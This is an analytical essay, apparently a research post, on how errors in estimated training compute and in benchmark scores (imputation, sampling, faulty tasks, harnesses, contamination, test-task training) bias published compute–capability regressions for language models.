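The error is e ÷ β, where β is the slope of the fitted line and e is how far the model's score is above or below that line. The error therefore depends entirely on e, whereas classical measurement error is unrelated to e.

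In the wide group of models from the last section, β was 0.50 and e had a standard deviation of 0.4, so the imputation error has a standard deviation of 0.8 orders of magnitude. Classical error of that size would reduce the slope from 0.50 to 0.29 and R² from 0.59 to 0.34. If every compute figure were imputed, the slope would stay at 0.50 and R² would be 1.

Real datasets contain only some imputed figures. If a share p of the models have them, the other figures are exact, and both groups have the same spread of compute and efficiency, then

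observed R² = true R² + p(1 − true R²).

In the narrow group of leading models, the true R² was 0.20. If 28% of the compute figures were inferred from benchmark scores, as on Epoch AI's list, R² would rise to 0.42. The effect would be smaller in practice, because Epoch AI takes the median of several benchmarks and a researcher may test the models on a different one. But models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so using a different benchmark doesn't fully remove the effect.

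A more cautious tracker could regress compute on the score and record the predicted compute. Best guesses usually produce Berkson error, which leaves the slope of a compute–capability fit unbiased, but not when they are based on the score, which is the outcome in that fit. For the five invented models, this method would put every imputed point on a line with a slope of 0.65, steeper than the fitted 0.50.

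The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how an improvement can be mistaken for extra training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which the June 2024 version gets 1.81 and the October update gets 1.97. Capability on this scale rises by an estimated 0.39 for each tenfold increase in compute, so imputation would give the October version 2.6 times as much compute as the June one. If Anthropic made the update by giving the same model a little more training, nearly all of that inferred difference would be an error.

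Imputation can hide inefficiency too. If the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, the model used about four times its recorded compute and performed worse than expected for that amount. The imputed figure puts it on the trend instead, so a researcher looking for diminishing returns at the largest scale would miss one of the most relevant cases.

### The exclusion rule and who follows it

In its guide, Epoch AI tells users to exclude compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute. Users can filter them out with the database field "Training compute estimation method", which Epoch AI has filled in for 1,449 of 3,731 models. Because a record can list more than one method, some estimates may rely only partly on scores, and the safest choice is to drop those as well.

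Filtering the list by confidence doesn't reliably separate imputed figures from the rest. GPT-4o's figure is imputed and GPT-4's comes from hardware and training time, but both are labeled Low-precision.

It is unclear whether Epoch AI's own chart excludes compute figures imputed from benchmark scores. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Denain notes that the trend leaves out models without a compute estimate, such as o1, but doesn't mention imputed figures. If the chart includes them, part of the trend repeats the assumption used to impute compute, since GPQA is one of the benchmarks Epoch AI uses for imputation.

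Ho and colleagues avoid the problem when they estimate the slope, because they use only three families of Llama models. They then use that slope to estimate how quickly leading models have become more efficient, which requires compute figures for those models too. In the main text they mention dropping distilled models, but not models with imputed compute. Any models with imputed compute that remain would make progress in efficiency look too slow, because imputation assumes that a new model is no more efficient than the reference models. Classical error instead makes progress from sources other than compute look too fast.

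The circularity is weaker if the outcome isn't a benchmark score. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversations with different models changed people's political opinions. For GPT-4o, they used Epoch AI's imputed figure of 3.81 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Across all models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the persuasive effect by 1.59 percentage points. In a separate fit to open models that they had fine-tuned in the same way, the increase was 1.83 points. That fit doesn't include GPT-4o, so the imputed figure can't be the source of the relation.

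Inferring compute from benchmark scores makes one comparison misleading. GPT-4o appears to have used almost exactly as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B (3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the study), but this may only be because the two models had similar benchmark scores. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues relied instead on industry insiders' claims that it used about ten times GPT-4's compute. The resulting estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP is much closer to the hardware evidence than Epoch AI's recorded figure is.

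Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave professional translators access to one of 13 models and found that they worked 12.3% faster for each tenfold increase in compute. The largest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic hasn't published that model's training compute, so the rightmost point in the fit depends on an estimate. If that estimate came from benchmark scores, the fit partly shows that translators work faster with models that score higher on benchmarks.

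People also lose the label when they copy a number. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) uses a "reported" training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI has no estimate for o1, but 3.8 × 10²⁵ is its imputed figure for GPT-4o, which suggests that someone assigned the number to the wrong model. The error probably does little harm here because the paper's conclusions don't depend on precise values.

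### Weaker forms of the same problem

Filtering on Epoch AI's field can't remove guesses from other sources, such as the *Models Table* figures that Mertens and colleagues used for closed models. If whoever made such a guess was influenced by how capable the model seemed, benchmark scores still indirectly affect the compute figure.

An estimate of compute based on price can still depend on how good the model is. Larger models cost more to run, so an outsider might guess a model's parameter count from what the developer charges. But a developer can also charge more for a better model. Suppose two models are the same size, but the developer charges twice as much for one because it is better. An outsider who assumes that price is proportional to size will estimate that the better model has twice as many parameters. If they also assume that developers increase training data in proportion to parameters,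 they will estimate that it was trained with four times as much compute.

Generation speed is probably a less biased clue to training compute than benchmark scores, because smaller models tend to generate text faster whether or not they are good. It is still noisy, since a developer can make the same model faster by using more chips or better software. These errors should be closer to classical measurement error.

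A guess about a model's size or compute can later be repeated as fact. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) gives GPT-4o's size as around 200 billion parameters without calling it an estimate. At that size, OpenAI would have needed about 32 trillion training tokens to reach Epoch AI's compute figure, roughly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Hackenburg and colleagues mark their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo as approximate, but 20 billion parameters and 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP imply 21 trillion tokens, which seems far too many for a model of that period. The two figures may describe different versions of the model.

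Other guesses give an undisclosed model the typical compute of leading models released at the same time. Such a figure contains no information beyond the release date, so it can't help a researcher separate the effect of compute from other progress over time. Benchmark-based estimates are also difficult to correct for newer methods. Epoch AI decided not to impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro because better algorithms would probably make the result too high. It isn't clear why the same concern didn't rule out an imputed figure for GPT-4.5, which came out in the same month.

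A model's reputation and its developer's wealth can also influence the estimate. Epoch AI judged that GPT-4.1's training compute was above 10²⁵ FLOP because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. GPT-4.1 has no numerical estimate, so it can't affect a regression, but it adds to the count of models above that threshold.

Checking whether a developer could have afforded the inferred compute can prevent some overestimates. Recraft V3 ranks near the top of image-generation leaderboards, but Epoch AI doesn't think its developer could have afforded 10²⁵ FLOP. The check is much less useful for OpenAI or Google, which could afford a large training run for almost any model. An unusually efficient model is therefore more likely to get an inflated compute estimate if it comes from a rich developer.

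## How much error is in the benchmark scores?

The benchmark scores in a compute–capability fit contain errors too. Random error in the scores lowers the correlation but doesn't bias the slope. Error that grows with compute or is larger for newer models changes the slope.

Suppose a model's recorded log-odds are too high by

v = c + gx + ht + noise,

where x is the base-10 logarithm of its compute and t is its release date in years. The constant c raises every point equally, so it changes only the intercept. If a researcher regresses scores on compute alone, and the compute figures are exact, the error adds

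g + hk

to the slope. Here k is the number of years by which release dates advance, on average, for each extra order of magnitude of compute. In the earlier example, where compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year and had a correlation of 0.7 with release date, k is 0.98. If scores became more inflated by 0.1 log-odds each year, the slope would be about 0.10 too high, a fifth of its true value of 0.50. Adding release date to the regression would remove this bias from the slope, but the inflation would then look like progress in algorithms.

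### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, so a model's score is partly luck. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

In log-odds, the standard error is 1 ÷ √(np(1 − p)). The table works this out for a model that scores 70%.

| | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
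| Standard error | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 95% confidence interval | 63.6% to 76.4% | 68.0% to 72.0% |
| Standard error in log-odds | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Equivalent change in compute, at a slope of 0.50 | Factor of 2.0 | Factor of 1.25 |

On a 200-question benchmark, a typical sampling error is as large as the effect of doubling the model's compute. This matters a lot when comparing two models but much less in a fit across many. In the wide group of models from the earlier examples, this sampling error would lower R² from 0.59 to about 0.55, while Likely-grade error in the compute figures lowered it to 0.41.

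The standard error formula assumes that questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a larger standard error when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. If each group has m questions and scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the formula gives.

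The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions in 588 groups. When Miller analysed results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was 1.34 points if the calculation accounted for the grouping and 0.44 if it treated the questions as independent. DROP therefore provides about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which repeats 250 maths problems in ten languages, accounting for the grouping made the standard error 1.9 times as large.

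Some of the error comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging the results. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts per question halve the variance of the score. Even unlimited attempts would reduce it by only two-thirds, because the random choice of questions would still add variance.

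The models in a fit usually answer the same questions, so if a benchmark happens to have unusually easy ones, all the scores rise together and the main effect is on the intercept. The simple formula therefore somewhat overstates the noise in a comparison between models. If two models' scores vary equally from question to question and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between them is half what it would be with separate sets of questions.

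### Faulty questions

A large benchmark can still have wrong reference answers or unfair tests. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished maths problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were correct. It released a corrected version in June, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), which addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed 12.

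Wrong reference answers distort the scores of strong models most. Suppose a third of the reference answers are wrong, for easy and hard problems alike, and no model matches a wrong answer. A perfect model would then score 67%. In log-odds, a model that improved from a true 20% to a true 50% would gain 1.18 instead of 1.39, while one that improved from a true 50% to a true 90% would gain only 1.10 instead of 2.20. The fitted line would be too flat at the upper end, where the largest models usually are.

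Correcting the benchmark creates a smaller problem for anyone who combines old and new results. If older models have scores only on the original version and newer models only on the corrected one, the newer models will look better than they should.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that each require a model to fix a problem in real software and pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the task description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

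OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number 82, or 16% of the full set. If all of them were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, slightly above the best score at the time, 80.9%. The true share of faulty tasks could be higher, because an audit of failed tasks tends to miss tests that are too lenient.

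OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

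By then, the best models were scoring 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. They couldn't have done that if 30% of the tasks were impossible, so models must pass some of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers assigned this fault to 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents to 4.1%. Models may also guess or remember what an unfair test requires. Faulty tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, so a researcher can't correct for them just by rescaling.

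### Test conditions

A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to play unfamiliar games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

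ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations to reuse earlier work. The adapter matters more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

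If we treat these scores as ordinary percentages, changing the harness adds 6.4 to Astra's log-odds. On the line for the five invented models, that increase corresponds to almost thirteen orders of magnitude of compute. The log-odds scale greatly stretches differences near 100%, but even on the original scale the gap is 37 points.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so Astra's score should have been compared with Sol's 62.7%. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

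The Standard harness treats every developer's model alike, while the adapter may be closer to how customers use the model. A compute–capability fit needs scores measured under the same conditions for every model. Developers' self-reported scores rarely meet this requirement, because each developer can choose the prompt, harness and number of attempts that suit its model best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement, for example, gives the 99.9% in its summary of results.

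In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested all their models with one standard setup. They note that their scores are sometimes lower than the published ones because they did not look for the best prompt for each model.

If a dataset uses developers' own scores for large closed models and independent scores for smaller open ones, score inflation rises with compute. Adding 0.2 to the log-odds of the two largest hypothetical models would raise the slope from 0.50 to 0.56.

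### Floors and ceilings

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that picks answers at random will score about 25%. This compresses the differences among weak models. If one model can answer 5% of the questions and another can answer 20%, and both pick at random on the rest, they will score about 29% and 40%. The gap between them is 0.50 in log-odds, compared with 1.56 if random answers earned no credit. A researcher can correct for a guessing rate r by converting a score s to (s − r) ÷ (1 − r) before taking log-odds, but the result is very noisy for models close to chance and undefined for those below it.

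Near 100%, differences between scores depend on only a few questions. A model that scores 95% on 200 questions has missed ten, and the standard error of its log-odds is 0.32, about twice as large as at 70%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once models have saturated or memorised much of a benchmark, most of the useful information comes from the few questions that are still hard and that no model has seen.

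Faulty questions make this worse because they lower the maximum achievable score by an unknown amount. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions are impossible. A model that scores 88% seems to have log-odds of 1.99, but it has answered 98% of the valid questions correctly, which gives log-odds of 3.78.

An S-shaped curve allows for ordinary flattening near 0% and 100%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted the upper boundary of GPQA Diamond scores for leading models with known compute and found that an S-shaped curve gave much the same result as a more flexible one. But if the real ceiling is 85% and the curve assumes 100%, a forecaster could mistake saturation for diminishing returns to compute. Dropping models that score too high or too low isn't a safe fix, because selecting models by score also flattens the slope.

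### Contamination

Contamination means that benchmark questions, or close copies, are in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, ran an early and unusually careful test for contamination on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They had people write a new set, GSM1k, and checked whether models did worse on it.

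The comparison is only fair if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. The problem writers therefore followed GSM8K examples with the same number of steps. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed the checks, and the researchers kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched the original answers in size. People trying to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models released before GSM8K also each did about equally well on both sets.

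Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families usually did worse on them, while the leading models of 2024 showed little difference. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation, though this relation explained only about a third of the variation. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop did not mean that a model could only recite memorised answers.

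For a compute–capability fit, this pattern would make the slope too low, because the inflated scores are mainly those of smaller models. Raising a small model's score from a true 60% to 68% adds 0.35 to its log-odds, as much as a fivefold increase in compute would at a slope of 0.50. The leading models may also have seen the questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, so Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the leading models could solve the problems anyway than that their developers had filtered the data better.

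A later analysis of older public models suggests that contamination doesn't change their rankings much. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 models on original questions from four benchmarks and on paraphrases of them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method usually detected deliberate contamination, flagging 62% to 75% of the models that other researchers had trained on the original test questions, depending on the training method. It flagged neither of the two models trained only on legitimate data.

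The method can also miss contamination. It measures each model's advantage on the original wording relative to a version of Llama 2 that Xiao and Cheng treat as clean, so it wouldn't detect any contamination that this version shares. It missed all the models trained on the paraphrases, though a third set of newly written questions detected them. Finally, a stable ranking doesn't guarantee a correct slope. If every model gained the same number of percentage points, the ranking wouldn't change, but the log-odds would rise by more for the models nearest 0% or 100%.

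Newer models are more concerning. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which had been in the prompt.

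| Base model | HumanEval tasks leaked | GSM8K questions leaked | Average over 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash fell from first place to last. It had also leaked 34.6% of the main GPQA set, whose authors had restricted access to the questions. The last column assumes that a model would fail every question it can recite, so it doesn't estimate what the models would score without contamination. The assumption lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, which is surely too severe. But the test also misses cases where a model can benefit from having seen a question it can't recite exactly.

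Later stages of training can also introduce contamination. The same researchers looked at Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On 14.3% of the 63 tasks, the model mentioned requirements that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor did so on 1.6%. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some may be mistakes.

OpenAI found signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced a feature required by the hidden tests. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. OpenAI gives examples but no rate, so we can't estimate from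 these results how much contamination raised the scores.

Researchers can't reliably remove contaminated results from a fit. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable detection method. Release dates don't help much, because nearly all models in current datasets came out after the benchmarks. Xiao and Cheng used dates to look for models that couldn't have seen the questions, but for 9 of 11 benchmarks they found none in a group of 12 models.

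### Training on the test task

A developer can raise a model's score without using any benchmark questions by training the model on similar tasks, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions added to the pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They show that it can seriously distort comparisons between old and new models, though they don't consider it cheating.

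They studied 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. All had known token counts, so the researchers could calculate compute as 6ND. They then fitted

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy and C is pretraining compute. The term r is the accuracy from random guessing, and cₑ is the point on the log-compute scale where models start to do better than that. Above this point, accuracy rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at the same compute. The last term, ε, is random noise.

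The advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Some or all of it may come from changes in training data rather than more efficient use of compute. In late 2023, developers began to describe putting instructions and question-answer data into pretraining, or choosing their data by its effect on benchmark scores.

To separate the two explanations, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. The gap shrank to about half a percentage point on both benchmarks, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The fits also became tighter, with R² rising from 0.94 to 0.99 on MMLU and from 0.90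 to 0.96 on GSM8K.

They also created the gap on purpose by training copies of the larger older models on the same task data. At equal compute, the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When they trained all the models further on task data, nearly all of the difference again disappeared.

Another experiment helps distinguish this effect from contamination. Researchers normally score ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. In this format, newer models had almost no advantage over older ones. When the models were instead given the options and had to answer with a letter, the newer ones scored much higher on the same questions.

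| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after equal task training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU without listed options | 0.8 | – |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | – |
| ARC Challenge with listed options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag with listed options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

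The figures give the size of each difference but not its direction, because some of the small remaining differences may favour older models. If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have had an advantage in both formats. Most of their advantage seems to have come from being better at choosing a letter.

To check whether the extra training had suited the older models better, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose the most favourable training setting for each newer model on MMLU and left the older models' settings unchanged. The remaining gap was still only half a point. A more serious concern is that equal training removed only 19% to 33% of the gap on two harder benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. This may be because the extra examples were less relevant, since MMLU-Pro questions usually list ten options and most of the training questions listed four. Cutting MMLU-Pro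 questions to four options made the remaining gap smaller and statistically insignificant.

Moving the November 2023 cutoff by two months changed little, and dividing the models by language instead of date gave a similar result. Models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU than models trained mainly on English, but the lead disappeared once all the models had the same task training. The cutoff is therefore partly a stand-in for which developers adopted these methods first.

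If a pooled fit leaves out release date and newer models use more compute, the fitted slope includes part of θ. Suppose half the models are newer, they use ten times as much compute as the older ones on average, and the standard deviation of compute is 0.95 orders of magnitude. The slope then rises by 0.28θ, which is 2.0 points on MMLU and 5.3 points on GSM8K per tenfold increase in compute.

If the fit does include date, task training makes algorithmic progress look faster than it is. For example, if accuracy rises by ten points for each order of magnitude of compute, a 7.3-point advantage looks like a fivefold gain in efficiency. The half-point advantage left after the adjustment would look like a gain of only 12%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much newer models had raised the best accuracy available at each level of compute. Giving the models equal task training reduced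 that improvement to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

Whether this counts as error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Learning to answer multiple-choice questions is a real improvement for a user who needs that skill. But MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, and a forecaster who extrapolates the trend usually wants to know about general capability.

Equal task training is a practical correction for open models. Doing it for the whole study took about 10,000 H100-hours, or around $20,000 at $2 an hour. Researchers usually can't do the same with closed models, which include most of the largest ones. The study's models also used no more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, so its results don't show how large the effect is at the frontier.

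### Composite scores

Many researchers combine several benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, builds on the method Ho and colleagues used for their capability scale. The method estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with capability. It can therefore compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

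Like averaging many compute estimates, combining benchmarks into a composite reduces random error but cannot remove an error that all the benchmarks share. If each benchmark has 200 questions and a sampling error of 0.15 in log-odds, averaging ten of them reduces that error to about 0.05. But if the model's scores also share an error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total error is still about 0.21, and adding more benchmarks cannot bring it below 0.2.

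Benchmarks often share errors. The extra multiple-choice training in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues affected scores on MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and GPQA, so an index built from those benchmarks would keep most of the distortion. Contamination can spread in the same way if a developer trains on many public test sets. ERNIE-5.5-Flash had the highest average in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* even though that average covered 20 benchmarks. A developer that uses its own favourable harness for every test also creates a shared error.

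A composite index can handle saturation by using harder benchmarks for stronger models. The strongest models' scores then depend on a few recent tests, because a benchmark that nearly every strong model passes barely distinguishes between them. One faulty benchmark can therefore have a large effect on the scores of the models whose compute estimates are also least reliable. Private questions, different formats and a single independent tester make it less likely that the same error appears in every score, so an index gains more from them than from another multiple-choice test, which would do little to limit this effect.

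## What do the published fits still show once error is allowed for?

The published fits leave little doubt that models trained with more compute tend to score higher. How much higher is less certain, and some of the best-known results depend on a few guessed compute figures. Errors in these figures matter less in fits within one model family than in fits that pool models from different developers.

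### Fits within one family

Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), an early pooled fit, tried straight and S-shaped curves. According to Ho and colleagues, it found that performance is moderately predictable from compute. They add that forecasting is hardest before scores reach the steep part of the curve. Ruan and colleagues point out that Owen combined public models from different families, which may differ in efficiency. Some of the unpredictability is therefore real variation between developers, and some may be error in the compute figures.

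The R² above 0.9 that Ruan and colleagues found within single families is fairly robust to errors in the compute estimates, because models in a family tend to share their largest errors. The three Llama 2 models, for example, have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and the same number of training tokens. If an outsider overestimated the token count by a factor of two, all three compute estimates would be too high by 0.30 orders of magnitude. The family would look less efficient than it is, but its slope would stay the same.

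Errors that vary with model size change the slope of the fit. If 6ND overcounts the smallest model's compute by a third but is accurate for the largest, and the family's true compute spans one order of magnitude, the fitted slope will be 14% too steep.

The high R² also limits the size of independent errors. Training compute for the Llama 2 models has a spread of only 0.42 orders of magnitude. With classical error, R² can't exceed the reliability ratio in a large sample, so an R² of 0.9 implies independent errors of at most about 0.14 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.4. The three Llama 2 points could line up by chance, but Ruan and colleagues saw the same pattern across many model families.

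Ho and colleagues plotted their combined capability scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against log compute and found a roughly linear relation. They also estimated the slope separately in three families of four models each. Capability rose by 0.41 per tenfold increase in compute for the first Llama generation, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

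A pooled slope, fitted to all models together, is probably too high because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms. Classical measurement error pushes the slope down, so the two biases can partly cancel. A plausible pooled slope is therefore weak evidence that the compute figures are accurate.

### A pooled fit of 809 models

Mertens and colleagues used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After correcting the scores for guessing, they fitted

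log-odds = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect.

The period effect is what all developers gained over time, the developer effect is one company's general advantage, and the model effect is whatever remains. Compute is calculated as 6ND. The analysis excludes ten reasoning models because the data don't include the computation those models use when answering.

| Sample | Models | Slope per tenfold compute | Standard error | R² |
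|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 | 0.192 | 0.526 |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.142 | 0.637 |
| Major developers, below median compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.240 | 0.683 |
| Major developers, above median compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.116 | 0.614 |

The slope of 0.789 (95% confidence interval about 0.41 to 1.17) means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 32% of the variation in scores to compute alone. The whole equation, including the developer and period effects, has an R² of 0.526, which leaves 47% of the variation unexplained.

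Random error has probably flattened the full-sample slope only a little. The model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much recorded compute as the one at the 5th, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 orders of magnitude. Only 16 of the 809 models have parameter and token counts from the *Models Table*. With Speculative-grade errors of 0.91 for those 16, λ is 0.96 if the rest have errors of 0.13, as the comparison of estimation methods suggested for well-documented models, and 0.89 if the rest have Confident-grade errors. The corrected slope would be between 0.82 and 0.89. The developer and period effects remove some of the true variation in compute, so the real attenuation is somewhat greater, but sampling error is still the larger problem.

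### Why the slope falls for larger models

Among the major developers, the slope above median compute is less than half the slope below it. The two slopes differ by about 2.4 standard errors if the estimates are independent. This figure may overstate the evidence, because standard errors are often too small when a sample has ten developers or fewer.

Attenuation could produce much of this drop. All the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are in the upper half, where most of the guessed compute figures probably are, so the errors are almost certainly larger there. If the errors were equally large throughout, dividing the sample by recorded compute would not make the slopes differ.

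Suppose all 16 guessed models are in the upper half, the other 45 have errors of 0.13, and the true spread within developers and periods is 0.5 orders of magnitude. With Likely-grade errors in the guesses, λ is 0.69 and a true slope of 1.096 would appear as about 0.76, so attenuation would account for roughly half of the observed drop. With Speculative-grade errors, λ is 0.52 and the slope would appear as 0.57, so attenuation would account for roughly five-sixths.

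Saturation at a ceiling explains less. If faulty questions capped scores at 95%, a rise from 30% to 75% would be a gain of 2.10 in log-odds instead of the apparent 1.95. Correcting for this would raise the upper slope by only about 8%. Correcting for a 90% ceiling would raise it by 18%.

The log-odds scale itself may matter more. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) derives from a standard scaling law that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. If this held at every score, the slope in log-odds would be about

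0.355 ÷ score,

or 1.2 for a model that scores 30% and 0.5 for one that scores 70%. Those numbers are close to the two slopes in the table, even though each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error rate by the same proportion throughout. On the other hand, Mertens and colleagues found that the log-odds curve fits their data well and that two lopsided alternatives gave very similar results.

The evidence for real diminishing returns is mixed, and the best support comes from the Llama families. Llama 3.1's slope is about a third lower than the average for the two earlier generations, and its largest model used 45 times as much compute as Llama 2's. Meta published the inputs for these models, so compute error is an unlikely cause. But each slope comes from four models, and the families also differ in their data and training methods.

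Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the slope had changed over time. It was slightly higher in the two later periods than in the first, by 0.13 and 0.16, but neither difference was statistically significant. If returns to compute had fallen sharply as models grew, the later slopes would probably have been lower. However, the test covers all 809 models, so small models dominate it.

Attenuation and the choice of scale could together account for the whole drop, so the drop isn't good evidence that extra compute has become less useful, though that remains possible. Mertens and colleagues published their data, so anyone could refit the upper half without the models whose compute was guessed. That would be a much better test than these calculations.

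### Moving GPT-4.5

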